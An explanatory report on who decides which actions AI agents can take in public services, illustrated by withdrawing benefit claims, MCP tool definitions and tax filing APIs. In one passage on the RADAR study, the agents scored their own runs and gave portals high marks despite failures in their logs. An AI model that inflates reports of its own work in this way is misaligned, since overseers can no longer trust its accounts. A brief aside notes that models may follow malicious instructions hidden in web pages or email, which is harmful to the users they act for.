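# Who defines the actions AI agents may take in public services

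## Action lists, agents and the parties involved

An AI agent combines a language model with tools, so it can act as well as write text. People have begun to use agents to find out what the state owes them, fill in government applications and contest official decisions. What an agent can do depends on the operations that a public service makes available to it. An action list is the set of named operations that an interface, a standard or a law allows. For a benefit claim, the list might contain lodge, amend and withdraw, or only lodge. Several institutions have a plausible claim to the job of writing the list and keeping it up to date.

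Suppose a person claims a benefit, finds work a week later and no longer wants the money. She asks the AI agent on her phone to withdraw the claim. The agent requests the list of available operations from the benefit office's system and gets back a single entry, "submit". With only that operation, the agent can send another claim but has no way to withdraw the existing one.

The claimant here is the principal, the person or business for whom an agent acts. Because she chose the agent, it is a citizen's agent. The benefit office is the public body, the government organisation that runs the service and receives the agent's requests. It is also the counterparty, the other side in this dealing. The agent sends requests to the office through an application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to request data or actions from another.

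The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for such connections. The service runs a server that describes the tools AI models can call, the agent requests the list of tools, and the model picks from it. The protocol allows the list to be empty and to change over time. If the claimant's agent guesses and calls a "withdraw" tool that is not on the list, it gets an "Unknown tool" error. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) puts this among the errors that a model is less likely to be able to fix, whereas if a date is in the wrong format, the model can read the error, correct the date and retry the call.

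MCP specifies how a server describes its tools, but not which tools a benefit office should have. Its maintainers are software developers. They kept control of the project's technical direction when they moved it into the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, according to their post about the move (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Whoever runs the server decides which tools are on the list, and in the claimant's case that is the benefit office.

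### Agents run by government and agents that citizens bring

Many of the agents now used in public services belong to governments. Estonia's Bürokratt connects AI assistants across more than 18 government organisations, according to the Inter-American Development Bank, and Ukraine has Diia.AI, a chat assistant that carries out state services. A public body that runs its own agent can specify it, test it before launch and answer for what it does. If the agent cannot withdraw a claim, that body can fix either the agent or the action list, because it owns both.

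An essay on Apolitical, a network for public servants, distinguishes these agents, which are deployed "by" government, from agents that citizens deploy "onto" it. The public body did not buy the citizen's agent, so it cannot specify what the agent does or test it. It also cannot choose the model, see the instructions, audit the reasoning or tell whether the citizen meant what the agent sent in her name.

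Who writes the list therefore matters more to both sides. The claimant picked an agent to serve her interests, but the public body decides what that agent may do. The body no longer has any control over the software itself, so the list is one of the few controls it has left. It has a good reason to keep the list short, since an unintended withdrawal of her claim could cost the claimant a month's rent. It may also have less defensible reasons, and a claimant who sees only one action on the list cannot tell which reason applied.

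In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other reputable sources blamed AI for a surge in requests to a public service. In 87% of cases, the surge came from legally fluent text that AI made easy to produce, and in almost all cases a person still did the rest of the process by hand. The researchers found no evidence yet of agents using government websites on their own. They point out that this would be harder to notice, because officials can spot AI-written text when they read it, but an agent that fills in a structured form leaves the same record as a person.

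Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, described in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* how he asked an agent whether his house's council tax band was fair. The agent reported that the band was higher than those of all his neighbours and proposed next steps, at which point he stopped it. He believes it would have gathered the evidence, written an appeal and submitted it, all for about 12 pence. Nobody knows whether the submission, which depends on the action list, would have worked.

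Governments have not settled how to deal with citizens' AI agents. Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic State*, ask whether governments should treat these agents as endpoints, much as they treat browsers, or build systems for them directly. Most services today are designed for a person at a screen. The digital services firm Ad Hoc observes in *Designing for delegation* that progress bars, validation messages and confirmation pages all presuppose someone who is present and making decisions. People who delegate a task have to set its boundaries beforehand, and they cannot sensibly permit or forbid an action that the service has never named.

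### Four layers that make an action possible

The agent can withdraw the claim only if the law provides for withdrawal and a standard names the act, so that everyone uses the word in the same sense. An interface must also offer the action, and a mandate, which is a recorded authority to take stated actions for someone else, must allow this agent to use it for this person. Different institutions are usually responsible for each part, so a missing option can be hard to trace and harder to repair.

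In the United Kingdom, people claiming Universal Credit and several other benefits may withdraw a claim at any time before the office has made a determination, under regulation 31 of the 2013 claims rules, *Withdrawal of claim* (2013). The notice takes effect on receipt. The right ends once the determination is made, so an agent that gets its instruction a day late might have a working withdraw tool that can no longer legally withdraw the claim. In the United States, the Social Security Administration's federal regulation, *Withdrawal of Application*, also permits withdrawal after a determination, on further conditions, including written consent from anyone whose own entitlement the withdrawal would undo.

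Names for actions can be confusing even where the law is clear. The US Social Security Administration's public page, *Cancel your benefits application*, uses "cancel" and "withdraw" for the same step. People can take this step only once, up to 12 months after approval, and must repay what they and their families received. The agency's staff instructions, *Processing Withdrawal (WD) Requests before Adjudication* (2024), cover requests that arrive before a decision. Withdrawing a retirement claim at that stage does not use up the single lifetime chance, so "withdraw" covers two actions with very different consequences. An applicant who lets a claim lapse by never sending the required evidence has not withdrawn it, and staff deny the claim.

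The claimant's agent might find an action called "withdraw" at one office, "cancel" at another and "close" at a third. A capable model will often guess correctly from the descriptions what each one means. But the guess concerns somebody's income, so an agent that is unsure ought to stop and ask. The lack of a standard then halts the agent without producing an error message. This gap is easier to fill than those at the other layers, because one well-written description can fill it for one office, but the same problem recurs at the next office.

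The failure in the opening case lies in the interface. Regulation 31 gives the British claimant three ways to withdraw: written notice to an appropriate office, a call to a telephone number that the Secretary of State specifies, or another manner that the Secretary of State "may decide or accept". Although legislation gives her the right to withdraw, the counterparty decides whether to accept an API call. She can still exercise that right by writing or telephoning, and her agent can draft the letter, but she can no longer hand over the whole task.

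In the United States, the channel a claimant uses can determine whether a request takes effect. Social Security staff do not treat a spoken request to withdraw a claim as a withdrawal. They need a signed and dated form or a written request, and if they cannot obtain one after following up, they decide the claim as if the claimant had never asked. The Social Security Administration's 2021 *Supporting Statement* describes the form as a PDF to complete, print and mail, with no fully public internet version. The agency's public page still offers the form to download and return by mail. An AI agent can fill in the PDF in seconds, but the form still needs a signature.

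The mandate determines whose signature counts. The American regulation accepts a withdrawal from the claimant or from a person who may sign an application for the claimant, and software is not obviously either. MCP connects the mandate to the interface by letting a server list only the tools that the caller's authorisation covers. The benefit office might therefore have a working withdraw tool but show the claimant's agent only "submit", because she authorised it only to submit. The agent would receive the same list if the office had no withdraw tool at all. If the tool is missing, the office needs new software, but if the authorisation is too narrow, the claimant needs to give a new permission. An agent that cannot distinguish these cases cannot tell her what to do next.

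### Calling an API and operating a website

An agent that finds no withdraw tool in the API can instead open the public body's website in a browser and use it as a person would. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) illustrates the difference between the two approaches with the scheduling of a meeting. An API-based agent calls a defined function, while one that works through the graphical interface opens the calendar, fills in the fields and clicks the buttons.

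The two routes give the agent different action spaces, meaning the sets of things it can do in a given setting. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser agent's action space as clicking on elements, typing text, going to addresses and managing tabs. It has no "withdraw" action, so the agent has to assemble a withdrawal out of clicks, and the public body no longer approves the agent's operations one by one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls this a trade-off between explicit semantics and interface coverage. An API defines precisely what each operation does, but an agent can reach more of the system through the screen.

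Lù and colleagues find that web APIs offer a far narrower range of actions than web pages do. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) gives an example from business software, where a user can build a daily automated email in a visual editor but the public API has no equivalent, so an agent confined to the API has no reliable way to create one. In another task from the same paper, an agent tried to switch to a different user's account through the API and received a success code, but nothing changed because the function depended on browser cookies. A similar fault in a benefits system would leave a claimant believing she had withdrawn a claim that was still running.

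Browsing costs more, though, and works less well. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) compared ways for agents to use websites for shopping tasks, such as product searches. Agents that read ordinary web pages had F1 scores on average 9 points lower than agents that used MCP or either of two other structured routes. F1 combines the share of an agent's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The size of the gap may be different for benefit claims. The paper also notes that APIs take extra effort to build and maintain, which makes wide adoption uncertain. That effort alone gives a public body with a tight budget a reason to offer agents only a "submit" action.

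Browser use weakens the public body's control because the agent can do whatever the website lets people do. The public body still has some control because it writes the website too. If it provides no withdraw button, the agent may still find a message box and type a notice of withdrawal into it, which is more than the API allowed. That notice counts only if the office accepts it, so the claimant again depends on the counterparty's discretion under regulation 31.

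The public body can also shut agents out. Schmitz and colleagues report that Japanese authorities blocked submissions to one public consultation by internet address, and websites use complicated logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to distinguish people from programs. A block on a website stops all of an agent's actions, including harmless ones, whereas an API lets a public body permit "submit" and refuse "withdraw". Since July 2026, every MCP request has also carried the identity of the calling software, according to the maintainers' release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Lù and colleagues warn that exclusion rules for automated visitors would block agents that assist disabled people as well as crawlers that copy whole sites. CAPTCHAs also no longer reliably distinguish people from programs. The Apolitical essay argues that when a limit on traffic does work, it becomes an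 unofficial policy on entitlements, set by infrastructure teams instead of regulators.

Lù and colleagues would prefer websites to build a separate interface for agents, with more actions than the API allows but fewer than a human user has. They want a working group of machine-learning experts to design a standard that defines those actions. That group could probably decide what "search" or "sort" should do on any website, but it would need help from people outside that field to decide what "withdraw" does to a benefit claim.

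### Three models for writing the list

There are three broad ways to assign the work of defining an agent's actions. They differ most in who can add "withdraw" when the benefit office has not offered it.

The public body can write the list alone, as the benefit office did in the opening case. It knows its own rules and computer systems, and it can add an action without anyone's agreement. Nobody else can add one unless the law changes.

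A common standard can bind the counterparties. In open banking, for example, banks have to let licensed outside firms read accounts and start payments when the customer agrees. The largest banks in the United Kingdom have had to do so through a shared specification that no single bank controls. Under a similar standard for benefits, an outside institution would define "withdraw" once, and every office that takes claims would have to support it.

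A government can instead adopt a framework for all its public bodies, with shared formats and rules for describing services, and leave each body to describe its own. The Apolitical essay tends to favour this approach because, it argues, governments have already solved problems like getting three hundred public bodies to publish good descriptions. The framework would let the claimant's agent read every office's list. But unless it also required a minimum set of actions, the benefit office could comply fully and still offer only "submit".

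## How a single action is specified: lodging, amending and withdrawing

Whichever institution writes the list has to define each action as well as name it. An agent cannot tell from the word "withdraw" alone whether the deadline has passed, what proof it will receive or whether the claimant can apply again next month.

### The parts of an action

For example, regulation 87 of *The Housing Benefit Regulations 2006* (2006) lets people claiming housing benefit, which helps with rent in Great Britain, amend or withdraw their claim at any time before it is decided. The table breaks the withdrawal into ten parts. The regulation sets the deadline and when the withdrawal takes effect, but whoever designs the interface has to decide most of the rest.

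| Part | Question it answers | Withdrawing a housing benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| Name | What do people and programs call it? | Withdraw |
| Caller | Who may use it? | The claimant, or an agent with a mandate to withdraw |
| Preconditions | What must be true first? | A claim exists and has no decision yet |
| Inputs | What must the caller send? | The claim number and a notice of withdrawal |
| Change of state | Where does the case go? | From lodged or under assessment to withdrawn |
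| Legal effect | What changes in law? | The authority no longer has a claim to decide |
| Deadline | How long is the action open? | Until the decision |
| Reversibility | Can the caller undo it? | No, but the claimant can make a new claim |
| Receipt | What proof comes back? | The time at which the office received the notice |
| Errors | What does a failed call return? | For example "already decided", with the way to appeal |

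A notice of withdrawal takes effect when the office receives it, so the receipt needs a time as well as a date. If the notice arrives at 10:02 and an official decides the claim at 10:05, the claimant has withdrawn in time, but without a timed receipt she would struggle to prove it.

The caller can be harder to identify than the table suggests. Australian businesses report sales tax, wage withholding and some other taxes to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) on a form called an activity statement. The ATO's developers' guide (ATO, 2025) describes one operation for submitting a statement but two permissions, "Lodge" for an original and "Revise" for a revised one, although both use the same fields. A business can therefore let someone correct its statements without letting them file new ones. Australian law also requires an intermediary to obtain a signed declaration from the taxpayer before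 lodging, so software with the right permission may still lack the authority to file.

Preconditions cause trouble when they exist only in guidance written for people. In *The infrastructure that makes agent-compatible public services possible*, Liivak (2026) describes an agent with a valid mandate that, because the eligibility rules are not clearly stated, applies for a benefit the citizen cannot get, and another that makes up a value because the form requires one. Liivak works for Nortal, a technology company with a government business, which stands to gain if governments pay for better descriptions. Still, the second problem also occurs when people fill in forms, for example when they type zeros into a compulsory telephone field.

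Good error messages help with some of this. GovStack's *Technical Step-by-Step Implementation Guide*, written for architects of government systems, recommends a standard format that identifies the type of error and the field that caused it. That is enough when a field is filled in wrongly, but an agent that tries to withdraw a claim after the decision may have filled in every field correctly. The agent needs to be told that withdrawal has closed and an appeal is open, and somebody who knows benefit law has to write that message. MCP leaves the service to define such errors. The July 2026 specification from Model Context Protocol (2026) sets aside one range of error numbers and lets each application define the others, so one council could use a number for "already decided" that another uses for "claim not found".

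Receipts matter most when a call fails halfway. On the forum of the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), a user named Amy (2024) described submitting a VAT return and getting an error. A second attempt produced the message "DUPLICATE_SUBMISSION", but the online account showed no return. This is one person's report, and the fault may have been in the accounting software. An agent in the same position could not tell whether it had filed the return. HMRC's *Amendments to tax returns* (2018) records that taxpayers wanted a receipt and acknowledgement when they amended a return.

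### A housing benefit claim as a state model

A state model sets out the stages a case can be in and the actions that move it from one to another. The simplified model below has six states: draft, lodged, under assessment, decided, withdrawn and under appeal. It leaves out several steps, such as when the authority reconsiders its own decision.

| From | Action | Who takes it | To |
|---|---|---|---|
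| Draft | Lodge | Claimant or agent | Lodged |
| Lodged | Amend | Claimant or agent | Lodged |
| Lodged | Withdraw | Claimant or agent | Withdrawn |
| Lodged | Start assessment | Public body | Under assessment |
| Under assessment | Amend | Claimant or agent | Under assessment |
| Under assessment | Withdraw | Claimant or agent | Withdrawn |
| Under assessment | Decide | Public body | Decided |
| Decided | Appeal | Claimant or agent | Under appeal |
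| Under appeal | Decide the appeal | Tribunal | Decided |

If the public body deletes "withdraw", two rows disappear and no remaining action leads to the withdrawn state. Once the agent has lodged the claim, it can only amend it until the public body decides. If the claimant has found work, the agent can add her wages, and the public body may then refuse the claim, depending on how much she earns. But she would then have a refusal when she wanted no decision at all. An appeal does not help, because it leads back to "decided".

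Now restore "withdraw" and delete "amend". All six states are still within reach, so the diagram shows no obvious gap. The loss appears only when the model also keeps track of dates. Say the claimant lodged on 1 March with the wrong rent and notices on 22 March, while the claim is under assessment. Each case can be written as a stage, a lodging date and a set of figures:

- Amending takes (under assessment, 1 March, old rent) to (under assessment, 1 March, new rent).
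- Withdrawing and lodging again takes the same case to (lodged, 22 March, new rent).

Regulation 87 treats an amended claim as if the claimant had amended it "in the first instance", so the corrected rent counts from 1 March. The replacement claim starts three weeks later, so she could lose three weeks of benefit unless another rule lets her backdate it. She could instead leave the typing mistake uncorrected, wait for the decision and appeal.

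In some services, applicants have to take back an application to correct it. According to Sakai City's *堺市電子申請システム：申請取下げ*, applicants using the Japanese city's online system should withdraw an application if they need to correct it during the application period. Applicants can lose their place in the queue this way. JAC's *Chapter 3.02. Preparation and application of a construction Specified Skills acceptance plan* covers a Japanese system for construction companies that want to employ foreign workers. A company that pulls back its application, edits it and resubmits it rejoins the queue according to the new date.

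If an agent can't amend or withdraw a claim, it can only lodge it, wait for a decision and then appeal. A public body that offers so few actions could at least let agents test a claim before lodging it. The Australian activity statement service, for example, has an optional "validate" operation that checks a statement without processing it, and software can call it any number of times.

### One word, several legal effects

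UK tax law has had at least three procedures for correcting a return. As HMRC described them in 2018, people could amend an income tax return online, on paper or, for some changes, by telephone, usually within 12 months of the filing deadline. Companies generally had 12 months too, but usually did not need a set form, so they could send a letter. Businesses could not refile a VAT return. They could correct a small error on the next return, but had to notify HMRC separately of a larger one. An AI agent that applied the income tax procedure to VAT would look for an operation that did not exist.

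In Australia, a tax agent amends an income tax return by sending it again with an amendment number, starting at 1. If the number is missing, the system treats the return as an original, according to the ATO's *Amendments and revisions in PLS* (2025). An amendment can change the tax assessment but cannot update the taxpayer's name, address or date of birth. HMRC's interface for annual self-employment figures instead lists "create or amend" as one item. An AI agent has to identify which convention applies before it sends anything.

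Someone who chooses the wrong action can also lose the chance to take the right one. Tax Adviser (2025) reports the case of Mrs Yaxley, whose tax HMRC had calculated on an interpretation that understated her relief. She wrote to HMRC to correct the calculation, but the period for amendments ended before her request was resolved, and she appealed to a tribunal. The outcome depended on whether she should have asked to amend or to appeal. An AI agent would face the same problem if its menu listed "amend" and "appeal" without explaining them.

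The meaning of "withdraw" also varies. Regulation 87 does not bar a new claim after a withdrawal and, unlike the American retirement rules, does not limit how often people can withdraw. HMRC's interfaces offer "delete" for some records, but a self-employed person who deletes a year's figures may still have to file a tax return. Shared names, like those in Germany's national catalogue of administrative services, help an agent find an action but do not determine the action's legal effect.

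### Filing interfaces in four countries

Japan's e-Gov portal, which passes applications to government ministries, has operations for lodging, correcting and withdrawing them. e-Gov's FAQ for developers, *電子申請API利用ソフトウェア開発時のよくあるお問合せ*, describes corrections as responses to an instruction from the ministry. If the ministry asks for a partial correction, the software sends correction data. If the ministry asks for a resubmission, or ends the procedure but allows one, the software sends the application again. The FAQ doesn't describe a way for applicants to start a correction when they spot their own mistakes.

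Applicants may be able to withdraw an application instead. Each e-Gov application has a flag that shows whether that kind of procedure allows withdrawal. The flag stays the same as the case progresses, so software must also check that the status is "arrived" or "under examination". An agent that reads only the flag could try to withdraw a case that has already closed. Applicants who signed an application in the standard format must also sign the withdrawal. e-Gov's format check covers only new applications, so developers cannot use it to test a withdrawal before sending it.

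HMRC splits filing across several APIs under Making Tax Digital (MTD), its programme for keeping records and reporting through software. The *Self-Employment Business (MTD) API* lets software create, amend and delete annual figures, but it lists no way to delete periodic figures. The *Individual Losses (MTD) API* allows all three actions for loss claims. The *Individual Calculations (MTD) API* lets software submit the final declaration for a tax year but lists no way to withdraw it. People can still amend the return through their software, as the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group explains. A help page from the accountancy firm Price Bailey describes a separate "intent to amend" calculation for a year already finalised. For companies, HMRC's API catalogue includes an API that can submit or amend a corporation tax return.

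Someone also has to maintain these actions. HMRC renamed "crystallising" to "final declaration" in version 3 of the calculations API. HMRC's *Edition 1* (2026), a newsletter for developers, lists version 1 of another API as deprecated in October 2025 and due for retirement in April 2026, which gave developers six months to move to version 2. An agent that relies on a written description of the old version could fail even though the taxpayer's rights have not changed.

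The ATO accepts an original activity statement once and up to nine electronic revisions after that. According to its guidance, the only way to find out whether the service will accept a revision is to try to lodge one, so an agent cannot tell a user beforehand whether a revision is possible. The lodgment management services the ATO describes let users report that no return is necessary, request a ruling and follow a return's progress, but not withdraw a lodged return.

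In the United States, taxpayers could lodge individual returns electronically for decades before they could amend them that way. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began accepting electronic amendments to individual returns in August 2020. By then, e-filing had been growing for 30 years, according to IRS's *Now available* (2020). The new option at first covered only returns for 2019, according to IRS's *Taxpayers will soon be able to file amended tax returns electronically* (2020). Until the change, taxpayers had to mail amended returns on paper, and the IRS received over 3 million a year, as The Tax Adviser (2020) reported. The delay continued despite demand for the change. IRS (2020) acknowledged that tax professionals had kept asking for electronic amendments and that its own advisory council had kept recommending them.

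| Interface | Lodge | Amend | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-Gov: applications to ministries | Yes | When the ministry asks for a correction | Yes, if the procedure allows it and the status is "arrived" or "under examination" |
| HMRC: annual self-employment figures | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "delete" |
| HMRC: periodic self-employment figures | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| HMRC: loss claims | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "delete" |
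| HMRC: corporation tax returns | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| ATO: activity statements | Yes | Yes, up to nine times | Not listed |
| IRS: individual returns | Yes | Since August 2020 | Not part of the 2020 change |

Most of these interfaces handle tax, where the lack of a "withdraw" action does less harm than it would in benefits. People have to file tax returns, so someone who makes a mistake usually needs to correct the return rather than withdraw it. A benefit claim is a request, and the claimant may change their mind. A benefit office that copied its list of actions from a tax API would therefore leave out one that its claimants need. Open banking has a similar gap, since customers cannot cancel some payments through the API.

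### A withdrawal as an MCP tool definition

For an imaginary council, the definition of the housing benefit withdrawal might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "withdraw_housing_benefit_claim",
  "description": "Withdraw a housing benefit claim that has no decision yet. Takes effect when the council receives it. Cannot be undone. A new claim will have a new date. After a decision, use appeal_decision instead.",
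  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "claim_number": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["claim_number"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The format has separate fields for the name and the inputs, but the precondition, deadline and legal effect go into the description as ordinary text. If the council leaves out the sentence about the new date, the definition is still valid, and the agent may tell the claimant that she will lose nothing by withdrawing and reapplying.

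The four annotations at the end are hints for the client, the software that connects the model to the service. A March 2026 post from Model Context Protocol (2026) explains how clients can use them:

- **Read-only:** the tool changes nothing, so the client might run it without asking the user. A tool that looks up a claim's status would qualify.
- **Destructive:** the tool does more than add something, so the client can show a warning first.
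- **Idempotent:** the client can safely repeat the call with the same inputs. Withdrawing a claim twice should leave it withdrawn, so an agent can retry after a lost connection.
- **Open-world:** the tool deals with outside parties or content, which the client should treat with more suspicion.

Lodging is harder to repeat safely, because a second call might create a second claim. A designer can prevent this by having the caller attach a unique reference to each request, so the system can recognise a repeat and return the original receipt. This would have saved Amy some trouble if the first VAT return had arrived.

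If a server gives no hints about a tool, the protocol's default is to assume that the tool changes things, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties. Many servers omit the hints, though, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

Hints also do not guarantee how a tool will behave. A server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files, so under the protocol, clients should trust hints only from servers they already trust. Hints do not stop a model from following malicious instructions hidden in a web page or an email either. The post distinguishes hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them. A council that wants to prevent withdrawals after a decision has to enforce that rule in its own system.

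Even an accurate hint can mislead in a public service. The post advises developers to mark additive operations as non-destructive. Lodging a claim adds a record and removes nothing, so a careful council would mark it that way, and a client might then skip the warning. But if the council offers no "withdraw" action, lodging is the one step the claimant cannot undo through her agent. The risk of lodging therefore depends on whether "withdraw" is also available, much as the post says of data theft that a tool's risk depends on which other tools are available in the same session.

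The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows custom metadata on tools, so a council could add its own machine-readable fields for deadlines and legal effects. But off-the-shelf clients will not act on fields they do not recognise. For every client to warn a claimant that she is about to lose her original date, the protocol's maintainers would have to accept a standard annotation for that warning. An MCP interest group is reviewing whether the four existing hints are adequate and considering six proposals for changes.

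## Public bodies that write the list alone

By default, each public body decides for itself what AI agents can do with its services. Several have published official MCP servers, whose tools so far let agents look up information but not submit, change or withdraw anything.

### Official servers that only read

France's national open data platform, data.gouv.fr, runs a server with ten tools that anyone can use. In *AI Agents Meet Federal Data*, the US Government Publishing Office (GPO), which publishes official federal documents on the GovInfo site, announced a public preview of its own server. Boston's technology department built a server for the city's open data portal, and MCP Market's directory entry *Boston Core* describes the server's tools.

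| Server | What an agent can do | Who wrote the list |
|---|---|---|
| data.gouv.fr | Search for datasets, publishers and third-party APIs; read their details; list a dataset's files; read rows of data; get an API's specification; get visit and download figures | The platform's own team |
| GovInfo | Search for and retrieve federal publications | GPO |
| Boston Open Data | Search for datasets, inspect their metadata and query their contents | The city's technology department |

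All three servers cover material that the public could already read. In an interview for PYMNTS's *Boston Tests If AI Agents Can Unlock City Data*, Boston's chief information officer, Santiago Garces, said the city started with open data because it is already public, which makes it a practical testing ground. If an agent misreads a dataset, its user gets a wrong answer, but nobody loses a benefit. According to StateScoop, Boston's data includes building permits and 311 requests, which are residents' reports of problems such as potholes. A resident's agent can therefore use the server to count the potholes reported on her street, but not to report a new one.

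The French tools are read-only "for now", and the documentation gives this as the reason that callers need no key. A tool that changed someone's records would have to identify the caller. Anyone can propose a new tool by submitting code, but a maintainer has to approve it. One existing tool fetches the specification of an API that another organisation runs, so that the agent can call that API directly. The other organisation determines what the agent can do through that API.

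GPO describes its server as a way for agents to "access live information and perform actions", but the preview offers only basic search and retrieval. GPO has invited developers to comment, so outsiders may influence the next version. India's server for official statistics grew from seven products to 21 (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026, in *RADAR*). The added products gave agents more data to read but no new kind of action.

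There is a good case for letting public bodies write these servers. In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues describe a pilot at the US General Services Administration with two datasets, one on local health and one on federal spending. AI models seldom found the right figure on their own, but they read it correctly almost every time when given a simulated API response. With an MCP server for each dataset, accuracy rose from 18% to 95%. The researchers want agencies to own such servers because agency staff know what the data means and unofficial servers already exist. They also propose a federal registry of official servers. The pilot tested only look-ups, so its results do not show how well an agency would design an action with legal consequences.

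Outsiders can write a list too, as long as the data is public. BetaNYC's *New Amsterdam's Open Government History* (2026) describes a civic group's MCP tools for New York City. The tools search all 22,050 sections of the city's charter, code and rules, look up City Council bills and votes, and find official notices such as contract awards. The council tool relies on an API that did not exist until 2017, and users need a free key from the Council. A group like BetaNYC can give agents a better way to read what the city publishes, but it cannot add an operation that the city's systems do not accept, so outsiders could not write a working "withdraw" tool for a benefit office this way.

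### Government assistants that carry out services

Some governments have assistants that go beyond reading information and complete services for people. Mykhailo Fedorov, as Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, described a model in which "just one request or a single voice message" separates a need from the result. Jordan and colleagues quote this as the direction behind Diia.AI. When it launched in September 2025, its first service was issuing a certificate of income. That is a sensible first action because a certificate does not change what the person is entitled to, and an unwanted one does little harm. A benefit claim would need more thought about how to undo it.

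The UAE Government (2026) has ordered half of its sectors, services and operations to use agentic AI by 2028. Its assistants will identify the right service, collect information, complete "permitted actions" and follow up on requests. A national committee has issued a design guide for the government entities that run the services. The emirate of Abu Dhabi also has its own services app, TAMM. Residents can choose what to ask for in such a system, but the government decides which actions to permit and runs the assistant that takes them.

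The United Kingdom is at an earlier stage. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about government services, and its team is experimenting with agents that could perform actions, according to *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025).

Citizens' own agents cannot automatically take the actions on a government assistant's list. The assistant may use internal connections that the public body has never published. If someone prefers a different agent, perhaps for help contesting a decision by the same government, that agent could then do less for her than the official assistant.

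### What agents can reach on ordinary government websites

If a public body has built nothing for outside agents, the agents have to use its website. *RADAR*, which three World Bank authors published in July 2026, is the broadest test of how well that works. It covers 166 countries and compares what chatbots can tell people about public services with how far agents can get in using a service.

For the chat test, the researchers asked AI models about 20 services in every country, including renewing an identity card, claiming unemployment benefit and contesting a tax assessment. Each conversation had about three questions, all in English, covering how to complete the task, whether there was a website, and a detail such as how long it would take. Two models then judged whether the answers gave specific, detailed guidance with official sources and were open about uncertainty, but not whether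 they were correct.

The agent test used a single service, getting a birth certificate. The agent had to find the official portal, locate the service and continue until the site asked for a login or other personal credentials. In one version of the test, the agent read the code of each page, and in the other it worked from screenshots.

In every country, chat scored higher than the average of the two agent tests, by a mean of 2.37 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Saudi Arabia, for example, scored 8.73 for chat and 3.61 for agents.

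The size of that gap deserves some caution because the two tests used different scoring schemes. Jordan and colleagues treat it as descriptive. All the agents connected from one region of the United States, so a portal that restricts foreign visitors would look less accessible than it is to the country's own citizens. In countries where municipalities issue birth certificates, the score may reflect one town's website.

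A more unusual weakness is that the agents scored their own runs. In early trials they gave portals 9 or 10 even when their own logs recorded substantial failures. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to require evidence for each score and had a second model audit the logs. Some scores may still have been inflated, but that would have favored the agents, so it cannot explain why they scored lower than chat.

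The models are also no longer new, and today's agents would probably navigate more of these portals. The chat test, in March 2026, used the August 2025 version of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a preview of Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. The agents that read page code used then-current models from the same four providers. The screenshot test ran in April and May 2026 without DeepSeek, whose API did not accept images.

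The test also found that most portals have nothing designed for agents to call, a problem that better models will not fix. One of the six parts of the agent score measured purpose-built machine interfaces, and it was zero in 84% of observations (each one model's assessment of one country). Jordan and colleagues suspect that heavy use of JavaScript and aggressive blocking of bots explain many of the low scores, although they did not measure either. If they are right, web developers have been limiting what agents can do even though no one decided on a list.

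Ministers may not notice how much agents' scores differ between countries, because the usual rankings do not reflect these differences well. The United Nations index of digital government accounts for 69% of the variation between countries in chat scores, but only 24% of the variation in scores for agents that read page code.

A low score is not always a fault. The researchers recommend making public information easier for agents to reach, but they exclude logins, payments and identity checks from that advice because barriers there may serve a purpose. Their test stopped at the login, and nobody has tested at this scale whether an agent could lodge a claim after logging in, let alone withdraw one.

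### A British prototype: the Agentic Legibility Stack

The Agentic Legibility Stack is an attempt to work out what UK departments would have to publish before agents could complete services for people. Its home page describes it as a prototype and "not a live government tool". The page credits no person or department as its maker, and the code belongs to the GitHub account "datadowns". Its examples name real departments, but nothing on the page makes it government policy. The demonstration services are renewing a driving licence, applying for Universal Credit, checking a State Pension forecast and, as a deliberately absurd test, becoming a robot.

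Each service has four documents that software can read:

| Document | Question it answers | Example from renewing a driving licence |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | What does the service do? | It costs £14 and takes ten working days |
| Policy | Who qualifies? | Applicants aged 18 or over |
| State model | What are the steps? | From "not started" to "identity verified" |
| Consent model | What data does it share, and why? | Name, date of birth and National Insurance number, to confirm identity |

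A later *Glossary* renames the four documents as identity, eligibility, journey and data sharing. The project's *Architecture & Integration Guide* adds an optional fifth, with instructions on how the agent should behave at each step.

Departments would write these documents themselves. According to the guide, they would not need to build an API or write code. *The Legibility Studio* describes a tool for drafting the documents and monitoring how agents use them. Every service would have the same format, which would help an agent that deals with several departments, but each department would still choose its own actions.

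Someone would also have to keep the contents accurate. Agentic Legibility Stack's home page gives 18 as the minimum age for renewing a driving licence, but the example in its *Concept Glossary* gives 16. An agent that relied on the home page would turn away a 17-year-old who is eligible under the glossary's rule. The mismatch does no harm in a prototype, but a live service would need a named owner for each rule and a way for outsiders to report mistakes.

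In this design, the language model cannot take an action that the department left out of the state model. Each turn of the conversation goes through 14 steps, and the language model runs in only one of them. It can propose moving the case forward, but ordinary code then checks the proposal against the state model and rejects any move that is not there. For services that connect to a department's API, the language model gets two tools, one to check eligibility and one to advance the case.

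The licence example leaves out withdrawal. It has 11 states and three possible endings: completed, rejected or handed over to a human. Its case records also have no "withdrawn" status. If a department modelled a Universal Credit claim in the same way, the claimant who has found work would have to rely on her agent to pass the case to an adviser. She could revoke her consent to share data, but that is different from telling the department she no longer wants the benefit.

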